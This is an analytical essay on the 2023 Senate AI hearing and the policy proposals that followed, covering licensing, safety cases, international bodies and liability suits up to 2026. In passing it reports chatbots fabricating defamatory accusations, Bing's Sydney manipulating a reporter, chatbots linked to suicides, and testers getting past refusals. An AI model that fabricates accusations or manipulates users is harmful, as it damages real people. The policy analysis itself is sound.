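Montgomery's best argument against a new agency was the delay. She did not want to "slow down regulation to address real risks right now". A new agency needs years to hire staff and write rules, while a bank's regulator can question the bank tomorrow. This is a good reason not to wait for an agency before doing anything else, but a weaker reason not to create one, because existing regulators can act while Congress sets it up, roughly as Booker had proposed.

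### What Europe added

Several senators compared IBM's plan with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Montgomery told Coons that the "conception" of the act was very consistent with precision regulation. When Kennedy pressed her for actual rules, she cited the act again, saying it would outlaw certain uses of AI as too dangerous.

Montgomery was right about the EU's original 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems mainly by their use. But five days before the hearing, two committees of the European Parliament had voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 has separate duties for what it calls general-purpose AI models.

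The act as adopted treats the bank's chatbot much as IBM's plan would. It classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a bank that turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring system takes on the legal duties of that system's provider.

The additional duties apply to the model whatever anyone does with it. Developers have to document how they built it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training material, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model, a tenth of the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order, the law presumes that the model could cause harm on a very large scale. The developer then has to test it for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

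Europe thus kept the part that Montgomery praised and added rules on the technology itself. The first group of duties is close to the disclosure she wanted from developers. The second is the kind of rule she had warned Congress against. It at least partly addresses Hirono's objection, because the developer of a very powerful model has to look for dangers before it knows who will use the model or for what.

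### What IBM stood to gain

IBM's proposal suited a company that sells AI to other businesses. In her written answers, Montgomery called for rules aimed at companies that deploy AI systems "that interact with individuals". IBM rarely deploys such systems itself, so the duties to tell the public about the AI and assess its effects would fall mostly on its clients. The duty to disclose training data was also less of a burden for IBM than for OpenAI.

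IBM also sells software for doing the assessments. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes a questionnaire in its watsonx.governance product for identifying the risks that may apply to each planned use of a model. A law that required companies to assess each use of their AI would probably bring IBM customers. The version of the foundation-models article that ChannelWise reprinted includes a request that policymakers "differentiate between different kinds of business models", which would also help a company that doesn't serve consumers.

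IBM's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. IBM was already making it in 2020, when it had no need to distinguish itself from ChatGPT, and stricter duties for banks and hospitals could make IBM's own clients slower to buy. Montgomery wrote in The Hill that her reasons had nothing to do with "corporate self-interest". It seems more accurate to say that IBM's principles and interests favored the same policy, and that senators had good reason to judge the principles on their merits and to do the same with OpenAI's proposal.

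### IBM's position since the hearing

IBM still wants governments to regulate uses of AI, but it has become less willing to support mandatory requirements. In 2023, Montgomery told senators that companies "should be required" to conduct impact assessments for higher-risk uses. In February 2025, after President Trump had asked for ideas for a national AI plan, she signed IBM's letter *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The letter lists "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" among the controls that the government could consider.

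This is a substantial retreat, because the impact assessment was the main difference between the rules for the bank and those for the restaurant guide. A bank that expects an embarrassing result could now skip it. IBM kept much of the rest of its proposal, including definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses, disclosure to the public, and separate duties for developers and deployers. In the letter, IBM accepted that foundation models might need new kinds of regulation "at some point", but considered untested solutions too risky for now. It praised a "permissive regulatory regime" and urged the administration to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws.

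Cox gave the Senate subcommittee a similar message that July. He said an AI model that summarises company filings should face different rules from one that trades on its own, and that Congress should rely on existing regulators. He emphasised open-source AI more than Montgomery had, and wanted to protect it from burdensome rules. IBM publishes details of how it trains its main models, called Granite, and Cox argued that openness was one of the best ways to manage risk because outsiders could inspect and improve a model.

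Cox's emphasis also differed from Montgomery's. She had told the senators in 2023 that AI was not "some fun experiment" to conduct on society. In September 2025, Cox told a House subcommittee that perhaps the most consequential risk lay in using AI too little (*Testimony of Dr. David Cox*, 2025). He recommended regulating "applications, not just technology". Despite the word "just", this was probably a loose statement of IBM's old position, because his testimony asked for no rules on models apart from transparency.

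In 2026 the dispute in Washington was more about who should write the rules. BSA, a software trade group whose members include IBM and OpenAI, offered testimony on high-risk uses, the category IBM had wanted Congress to define. The White House meanwhile took up the preemption that IBM had been requesting since June 2023. An executive order in December 2025 directed officials to draft recommendations for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the resulting recommendations, which included preemption of certain state AI laws.

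Preemption can strengthen or weaken regulation, depending on what replaces the state laws. Under a single national rule, a company like IBM would not have to follow different definitions of "high-risk" in different states. But if the national rule makes impact assessments voluntary and cancels a state law that requires them, the bank's loan applicants have less protection than before.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan was promoting the revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that technology companies had lost the fight over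 preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was considering a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

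## Gary Marcus's case for independent scientific oversight

IBM's plan would have companies assess their own systems, and Altman never said who would choose or pay the auditors he proposed. Marcus did not want either arrangement to depend on a company's assurances. He told the senators that the industry's preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should.

Marcus argued that AI systems state falsehoods fluently, that nobody can predict when they will do it, and that outsiders don't know what went into them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from published material whether a model is safe, and insiders have commercial reasons not to look too hard. He quoted OpenAI's original aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Seven years later, he said, the company was largely beholden to Microsoft, whose competition with Google over search had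 led Google to rush out products too.

His best evidence of that pressure was a comparison between two Microsoft chatbots in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which he wrote with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. Microsoft withdrew the first, Tay, in 2016 after it began producing racist abuse. In February 2023 the company's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Similar incidents turned out to have happened months before the launch, but this time Microsoft kept the product running. Marcus told Booker that he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that Microsoft's decision turned him from technical writing to policy.

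Two cases aren't enough to show that competition made the difference, and Microsoft did limit the length of conversations within days of the reports. But if the company knew about the earlier incidents, as Marcus and Rempel Garner thought likely, an outside reviewer who also knew about them might have delayed the launch.

Marcus thought governments couldn't oversee AI alone because most lacked the necessary speed and knowledge. He wanted independent scientists to work with officials and examine AI systems before wide release. The scientists would provide the expertise, and the government would use its power to make companies give access.

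### The three incidents

Marcus's account of the falsely accused law professor was accurate. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) explains how the professor, Jonathan Turley, came to be accused. Eugene Volokh, a law professor in Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools and told it to include at least five examples with quotes from newspapers. Three of the five appeared to be false. The one about Turley placed him at a university where he didn't work, described a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a Washington Post article that the newspaper could not find.

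Volokh's request for five examples probably made invention more likely, since a model with only two real cases may still produce five, but many people ask questions that way. When the Post's reporters repeated the request, the free version of ChatGPT declined it. Microsoft's Bing repeated the accusation, and its sources included Turley's own article about being falsely accused. A review of the model before release could not have caught Bing's error, because Turley's article didn't exist yet. 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT broke when users asked about Turley or another law professor, which looks more like a filter on their names than a fix for the underlying problem.

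The suicide Marcus mentioned is harder to interpret. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) describes a Belgian father of two who had talked to a chatbot for six weeks. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations, and a psychiatrist he had sometimes seen thought so too. But he had also been intensely anxious about the climate for about two years and had gone through a crisis long before he found the chatbot. Marcus told the senators that the model "seems to have played a role", a claim about as strong as the evidence allows. He wrote in an essay on the case that causality could not be fully established and that the man was clearly already vulnerable.

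Marcus was also right that the model was open-source. It was GPT-J, which anyone could download, although La Libre described the chatbot as using ChatGPT technology. The case shows a weakness in his main proposal, because a review reserved for products on the scale of 100 million users would have missed a start-up's chatbot with far fewer. An agency could have closed the start-up's service, but it could not have recalled GPT-J. Marcus did separately ask Blumenthal for "really tight regulation" of medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. That would regulate a particular use of AI, much as IBM wanted.

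Marcus's account of Auto-GPT is the least accurate of the three. He said that OpenAI released plugins a month after GPT-4, and that these led others to build Auto-GPT. But GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced the plugins nine days later, and Auto-GPT appeared on 30 March. Auto-GPT did not need the plugins, because its developer, Toran Bruce Richards, used the model access that OpenAI sold to programmers generally. The program takes a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks and works through them with tools such as a web browser.

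If anything, the true dates strengthen Marcus's point, because only 16 days after the release of a chatbot's model, an outsider had turned it into a program that acts without step-by-step instructions. The "drastic" security consequences he thought possible did not follow from Auto-GPT. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. But similar programs have since become ordinary products. By March 2026, more than two million people a week were using Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software.

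### Three answers to Kennedy

When Kennedy asked for specific rules in plain English, Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. If a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy called this a good suggestion but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

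His second reform was a nimble agency that would follow products after release and have the authority "to call things back". He told Durbin that it should probably have Cabinet rank, because the number of risks and the speed of the field required full-time attention. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point. Directors under a commissioner might each handle a technology, such as chatbots or driverless cars, or a danger, such as cybercrime or market manipulation. The agency would also coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in the law.

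This agency would have more power over recalls than its model, the FDA, which generally can't order a company to recall an ordinary drug. The FDA asks the manufacturer to do so, and can withdraw its approval or go to court if the manufacturer refuses. Marcus didn't say what would trigger a recall, but the Sydney case suggests he meant a temporary withdrawal while the company fixes the fault. That is easier with software that a company runs on its own computers than with pills already in people's homes.

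The third reform was public money for research into trustworthy AI, including systems that can reason about what they are doing. This would have steered money towards the kind of work Marcus had long recommended. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he described his long disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind today's models. Marcus prefers symbols, meaning explicit representations that a program can manipulate by rules. He told the senators in writing that generative AI was "not a good substrate" for reasoning about human values.

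The models of 2026 reason and plan far better than GPT-4 did, largely because developers built on large language models. That counts against Marcus's choice of method but not against the funding, since companies have less reason to pay for safety research that won't help them sell anything. The agency would have needed some of that research too, because, as Marcus told Booker, good tools for detecting misinformation, and probably for spotting a sharp rise in cybercrime, did not yet exist.

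### How a safety case would work

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence and open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to release. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill many people at once. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died.

Marcus told Hirono that a developer should have to "say why the benefits outweigh the harms" before getting a licence. Outside reviewers with scientific expertise would then ask whether the developer had addressed enough of the dangers. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, whose makers would have had to show that it created no cybersecurity problems or that they could deal with any it did create.

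Suppose a company wants to offer a similar program to 100 million people and claims that it won't seriously help criminals break into computers. The company argues that the program fails at most attacks an amateur couldn't manage alone, that it refuses to attempt those it could carry out, and that when a refusal fails, the company's monitoring catches the user within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence: attempts by skilled testers to get an attack out of the program, a record of how often they got past its refusals, and a drill in which people posing as criminals tried to evade the monitoring.

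The reviewers look for the weakest stage of the company's work. If the testers used the model without internet access but the product will have it, for example, the reviewers might tell the company to repeat the tests. In his written answers, Marcus compared the process to academic peer review and said reviewers should be able to demand more data and further safeguards. Unlike an author rejected by one journal, a developer could not turn to a different set of reviewers.

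Marcus did not say when the agency should refuse approval. Presumably it would do so if the company failed to show that the benefits outweighed the harms or withheld what the examiners asked for, and it would hold the product back if the evidence was inconclusive. Under Altman's tests, by contrast, a model passes once it meets the listed thresholds, and a danger that isn't on the list goes unexamined. In a safety case, the developer has to set out which dangers it considered, so an outsider can see what is missing. The developer also has to explain why a good test score should count as evidence, which matters if the model has seen the questions before.

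The disadvantage is that the company that wants the release writes the argument, and the reviewers need to be nearly as expert as its writers to find its flaws. Marcus also warned about regulatory capture, but he did not say who would appoint the reviewers. In his written answers on copyright, he wanted companies to pay for random or periodic inspections, which may indicate how he would fund the reviews. That could work here if the agency chose the reviewers and the company only paid for them, as drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews.

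### What would replace a clinical trial

Researchers typically test a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands, comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. This works because the drug has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, and doctors can measure whether patients get better. Carpenter's doubts about what exactly the product is and which harms an agency should look for apply fully to Marcus's plan.

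Chatbots can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, whereas patients in a trial accept possible side effects in the hope of a benefit. Turley was not using ChatGPT when it generated an accusation against him, so even a carefully run trial would not have included him if it enrolled only users.

Other methods could serve some of the purposes of a drug-style trial. To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, experts can try to make the model do harm, which requires no volunteers. To measure effects on ordinary users, researchers can run an experiment much like a drug trial. Jakesch and colleagues did roughly this when they had some participants write with the help of an opinionated model. An agency could ask for a larger version that checked whether the change in opinion lasted.

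Both methods would miss rare harms. If a fault seriously injured one user in a million, a trial with 3,000 users would almost certainly find nothing. Release to a million people would produce one case on average, with a better than one-in-three chance of none. Ten million users would produce about ten cases and 100 million about 100, so the agency would prevent roughly 90 injuries if it stopped the release at ten million.

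The strongest argument for releasing AI in stages assumes that somebody will notice the first ten cases of harm and connect them. The Belgian death became public because the man's father-in-law wrote to an AI expert he had seen on television. For a harm like an engineered virus, even one case is too many, so the review has to come before anyone gets the product.

Marcus and Rempel Garner cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, as an example of what loose oversight allows. The drug's history in the United States supports Marcus's case for independent examiners, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data and the company never got approval. But the company had meanwhile given American doctors large quantities of the pills as experimental supplies.

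ChatGPT shows how a light rule for research can fail. OpenAI called it a research preview, and two months later it had 100 million monthly users. Marcus wanted little more than registration for small research releases but much greater scrutiny for large ones, so the label would not have spared OpenAI that scrutiny for long. The agency would still need to cap the number of users until its reviewers had finished. At the hearing, Marcus suggested a rough limit of between 10 million and 100 million people.

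### Research, deployment and the pause letter

Late in the hearing, Hawley said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on further AI development, and asked whether they were right. Marcus, who had signed their letter, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems like GPT-5 and was supportive of other research or neutral about it. The letter's wording, quoted in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, supports his description of its scope.

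Hawley then asked whether Marcus endorsed the moratorium. Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He thought the focus should be a moratorium on "deployment until we have good safety cases". Under that policy, a laboratory could train GPT-5 immediately but not deploy it until it had a good safety case, whereas following the letter would mean not training it for six months.

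Marcus and Rempel Garner had made the same proposal before the letter existed. They rejected both the status quo and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's proposal to shut down AI research completely. They preferred to let controlled research continue and to pause large-scale releases until governments had a framework for judging safety. The letter went further than Marcus's own view on training, but he told Booker he had signed it to draw attention to the problem.

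Altman thought the letter had the wrong frame. He put more weight on audits, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and standards that a model had to pass "before training". On this point, his stated rule would have applied earlier than Marcus's. He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months after the first six. He added that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 once it was trained, and that he did not yet see a reason to hold off training its successor. Montgomery wasn't sure that a pause was practical and wanted companies to use the time to put safety first. When Hawley suggested that a pause would help them do that, she repeated that safety protocols should be the priority.

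Blumenthal was "very, very worried" about halting AI development outright because adversaries would continue. Marcus distinguished research, which he said the country needed to keep pace with its rivals, from release "at really massive scale". He said a company could release a product to one million or ten million people, but not to 100 million or a billion, and could then "close the barn doors before the horses leave". Booker saw no body that could enforce a pause. "Nobody's pausing", he said, and Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic.

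The distinction is a good reply to Blumenthal. China would gain very little if an American chatbot took some months longer to reach 100 million users, and the delay would mostly reduce the company's revenue. It is a much weaker reply to people who feared the models themselves, because a thief can steal an unreleased model and a developer can lose control of one. The number of users is a sensible measure for false accusations and bad medical advice, which grow with the audience, but one user is enough to cause harm with a weapon.

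### A laboratory, an inspectorate or a panel of scientists

The international proposals at the hearing sounded similar but called for bodies with different jobs. Marcus said the world might ultimately need something like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva funded jointly by a group of governments, but for AI safety. He had first suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. In a later essay, Marcus argued that some problems were too complex for any single laboratory and not profitable enough for the big companies. He wrote that all the companies' work on safety had still not produced a way to guarantee that a language model's output is factual. A laboratory could work on that problem but would have no power to forbid anything. Durbin may have imagined a regulator, since he called CERN an "international arbiter of nuclear research".

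In April 2023, Marcus and Reuel had also called for a neutral, non-profit body in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. It would bring together governments, companies and academics to look for technical solutions and ways to govern AI. Durbin asked how such a body could get authority over companies everywhere, and Marcus said this was probably "over my pay grade". He expected the companies to support it, because otherwise they might have to train 190 models, one for each country, which would use a lot of energy. This was an exaggeration, since a developer can usually adjust one model to local rules without retraining it from scratch.

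Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that an empowered government could monitor people's use of AI and punish uses it had not approved. Marcus and Reuel had not asked for such powers, but an agency strong enough to satisfy Durbin would need some way to compel compliance, and the objection would then deserve an answer. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* later went further than Marcus had, proposing a United Nations agency that would help decide which AI products could go on the market.

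Altman answered Durbin by citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. He argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would have to accept, because the most capable models need specialised chips and it has power over the few companies that can provide them. He admitted that the idea sounded naive. When Graham objected that nothing would work without China, Altman said the controls need not come from a world organisation, as long as they had global effect.

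The chip argument is the only one made at the hearing that explains why a reluctant country would comply, though it would no longer apply once that country could make its own chips. The IAEA is a less comforting precedent, and Blumenthal listed it among agencies with more failures than successes. It can inspect and report, but it depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons.

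Coons preferred the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. He said the panel had given countries a common understanding of what was happening, though they still disagreed about strategy. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, makes a similar case, citing how little is known about what is going on in AI. A panel is the easiest of these bodies to create because governments give up no power to it, but without that power it can't stop a dangerous release. When Coons asked who should convene the countries, Marcus thought the UN should have a strong voice and mentioned work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but said he wasn't qualified to choose.

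Welch was "much more confident" in an American agency than in international discussions, and thought that good American rules were the more effective way to begin. Altman believed the country could do both. Starting with American rules had a practical advantage in 2023, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all American companies and Congress could have regulated them without a treaty. But Durbin had already pointed out that even a great American agency would have no authority over what arrived from abroad.

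### What exists in 2026

The European Commission has the closest equivalent to the recall power Marcus proposed. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send officials a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining the risks and why they consider them acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the report to be approved, so the EU lacks the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until reviewers are satisfied.

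Outside scientists in Britain and the United States now examine some models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. This hardly happened when Marcus testified. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or block a release, and the American framework for early access is nominally voluntary. When the US government forced two models off the market in June, it used export controls, with no published safety case and no formal role for independent reviewers.

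Coons has come closest to getting his international body. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to assess research on its risks and benefits, but the panel can't inspect companies. The European Union has started a pilot programme that its officials compare to CERN, but its main purpose is to help scientists use AI in their fields, not to make AI safe. Nobody has built Altman's version of the IAEA. The United States does use its control over the chip supply, but mainly to keep advanced chips from China rather than to bring other countries under a common safety standard.

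## Lawsuits as an alternative to a new agency

Licences, audits and safety reviews all need a regulator. Hawley, who thought industries usually captured their regulators, asked late in the hearing why Congress didn't "just let people sue you". Lawsuits would use existing courts, and an injured person could sue without first persuading an official to act. But an AI company might have been able to claim the legal immunity that had protected social media companies from lawsuits.

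### One lie, two publishers

Suppose a student falsely writes on a social network that a professor sells good grades. The professor can sue the student for defamation. She normally can't sue the network, because Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The network keeps this protection even if she reported the post and the network left it up.

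Now suppose nobody has posted anything, but a chatbot produces the same sentence when a parent asks about the professor. There is no student to sue. The shield covers only information that "another" content provider supplies, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The company behind the chatbot seems to fit that definition, so Marcus's distinction between reproducing and generating content is close to the one in the law.

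The company could argue that the parent typed the question and that the model learned its phrasing from text other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages, and a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word does much the same thing. But an accusation that appears on no web page is much harder to describe as someone else's information.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in February 2023, during arguments over YouTube's recommendations, that Section 230 doesn't protect AI that writes something new. The Supreme Court decided that case two days after the Senate hearing without ruling on Section 230. In June the law firm Proskauer still considered the question open in *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023). Marcus had likewise told Hawley that people were speculating about Section 230 but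 "it's not solid".

### What Altman conceded

Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 did not apply to generative AI and that developers should not have full immunity. He asked what Congress should learn from the law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman answered, "I don't know yet exactly what the right answer here is." He wanted a new framework. He said that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility, but that users and the businesses that build products on a model did too.

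Graham pressed for a more definite answer, asking Altman to confirm that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. Altman said "Yes" and added that he didn't think the law was "even the right framework". Graham then asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed him. "That is beyond my area of legal expertise," Altman said. Graham asked again, this time about AI that could ruin people's lives. Altman said yes, but then turned to what the law should provide, saying "there needs to be clear responsibility by the companies". Asked once more about legal protection like Section 230, he said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that."

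When Hawley proposed a right to sue, Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" He believed that other laws already set standards under which they could, and said that clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would "definitely" be a good thing.

Altman had disclaimed legal immunity without saying what an injured person should have to prove. Without immunity, a court will hear the case, but the plaintiff can still lose if the law requires evidence she cannot get.

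Durbin asked in writing which features a liability framework should have. Altman replied that AI companies, businesses that build on their services, and users should each be responsible for the choices they control. He said rules that were too strict would lead companies to restrict what their models could do, harming free speech and education, while lax rules could let a company profit at society's expense. He suggested considering whether a developer had "clearly stipulated" which uses it allowed "or developed reasonable safeguards", and whether the user had ignored the developer's rules or got around the safeguards.

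These considerations are sensible, but they aren't a rule, and Altman named no case in which OpenAI should pay. The "or" also favors developers, because a company with poor safeguards could still point to a prohibition in its terms of use.

### How a lawsuit regulates

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure people in her position. She must also show that the company failed to take that care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss for which a court can award money.

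The hard parts of suing over a chatbot are proving fault and proving causation. The evidence of fault is mostly inside the company. A plaintiff whose case gets far enough can demand internal documents, which gives her lawyers some of the access that Marcus wanted for scientists. Causation can be even harder to prove, as it would have been in the case of the Belgian suicide.

American judges often explain fault with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

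cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm.

Suppose a product has 10 million users, and each year one in a million suffers an injury that does $1 million in harm. The expected harm is 10 × $1 million = $10 million a year. If a safeguard costing $3 million a year would prevent these injuries, leaving it out is careless. A company that expects to pay for all ten injuries will install it before anyone sues. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives this incentive as the main attraction of liability, since it makes testing before release worth the money.

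The company's own calculation is a little different, however:

expected payments = injuries × share of victims who sue and win × average damages.

If only one victim in five sues and wins, the company expects to pay $2 million and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Class actions, in which many people bring one case together, raise the share of victims who recover something. Punitive damages raise the average award. Hawley wanted class actions, and he mentioned a sum of $100 billion to Montgomery.

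Congress could also drop the need to prove fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models, because victims would find it hard to prove a defect. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion pandemic than from a $10 billion accident, so Altman's licence has the advantage for harms on that scale.

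Lawsuits can also discourage honesty, because a company that records a danger in its test results creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Altman warned Durbin against rules that led companies to disclose less. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an alternative in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. IBM's 2020 paper proposed something similar. The risk is that victims give up their claims in exchange for an audit that finds very little.

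### Marcus's objections and Hawley's reply

Hawley proposed a broad federal private right of action, a law that would let injured people sue without waiting for an agency. His examples were people who had received medical or election misinformation.

Marcus said lawsuits would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" but would be too slow, because litigation "can take a decade or more". Hawley asked whether he really thought lawsuits would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was itself "a powerful tool".

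Marcus was talking about how long a lawsuit takes to reach a judgment, and Hawley about how soon a company afraid of losing changes its product. A case that lasts ten years can still change the product in its first month if the company thinks it might lose. But the law has to be clear enough for the company's lawyers to see that risk, and Marcus's second objection was that it wasn't. He said existing law left gaps over copyright, and that nobody would know which laws applied to some kinds of market manipulation.

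Marcus's best example of a harm that lawsuits would handle poorly was "wholesale misinformation", in which someone produces billions of false items. If a campaign of fake posts did $5 of harm to each of a million voters, the total would be $5 million, but no voter would hire a lawyer to recover $5. A class action can combine small claims, but every member must still have been harmed personally, and federal courts generally reject complaints about damage to the public as a whole. Klobuchar had already made a related point about local newspapers, which could not afford to "go out and sue all the time".

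Some of Hawley's examples would therefore make stronger lawsuits than others. Someone who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice can show a court an injury, medical bills and a record of the conversation, but a voter who saw false claims about a candidate has almost nothing to show. Marcus didn't want to take litigation "off the table". When Hawley said Congress could easily declare that Section 230 did not cover generative AI, Marcus called that "an important start".

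### IBM's duty of care

Montgomery had told Graham that IBM wanted liability to depend on a standard of reasonable care. After Hawley's questions, Blumenthal said that the duty of care Montgomery had suggested "fits the idea of a private right of action", and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right."

But twenty days later, Montgomery opposed such a right in writing. She also told Durbin that AI did not need a new liability framework, because common law, the rules judges develop case by case, could settle most questions. IBM did not want Section 230 extended to AI either.

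The two positions are closer than they sound. IBM originally proposed its reasonable-care standard for Section 230, so that an online service would keep its legal immunity only if it took reasonable care. That condition would not create a new right to sue. IBM also accepted that people could continue to sue under the common law. But Montgomery's "exactly right" is consistent with her written answer only if she was agreeing with just half of Blumenthal's sentence.

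A rejected loan applicant would lose little under IBM's position, because American credit law already lets her sue over discrimination. For a harm that no such law covers, a person might have only the common law and one of the agencies that Coons had complained were under-resourced to rely on.

### The bill to remove the shield

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023, less than a month after the hearing. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that the bill would let people harmed by generative AI sue in federal or state court.

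The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would stop companies from using Section 230 against a claim if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". They would keep their protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill would remove a possible defence but would not create the new right to sue that Hawley had proposed in May, so the professor would still need to win under ordinary defamation law.

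The word "involves" is also broad. A network that used generative AI to translate the student's post could arguably lose its protection for a lie the student wrote. In December a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the industry group Chamber of Progress said the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

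Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). Hawley had called the fix easy, but the bill went no further in that Congress.

### What happened in court

The first important test began three weeks after the hearing, when Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had fabricated embezzlement accusations against him in an answer to a journalist. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damages. The ruling rested on the ordinary elements of the claim, not on Section 230, so the June 2023 bill would not have helped Walters.

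In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and took his own life. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let a product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* places the decision among the first to treat an AI system as a product. If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can sue over its design, such as a lack of protection for children, instead of over any single sentence it produced. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

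In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use. Altman had suggested in his letter to Durbin that a court might do much the same. According to press reports, OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the protection Altman had told Graham the company was not claiming. Defendants routinely list every defence they might need, and this one may fail.

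Hawley's prediction about the threat of lawsuits seems to have held up fairly well. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Lawsuits were not the only pressure. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement, though that bill followed testimony from parents who were suing.

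Marcus was too pessimistic about the speed of lawsuits, at least in these cases. Garcia got a ruling in seven months and a settlement in about fifteen, and Walters lost after two years. After more time than either case took, Congress had still not settled whether Section 230 covers AI.

He was also partly wrong about copyright. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for having downloaded pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Harm spread this thinly normally doesn't reach the courts, but copyright law allows damages without proof of a measured loss, and a class action combined the claims. However, the same judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which would leave Blackburn's songwriters with little.

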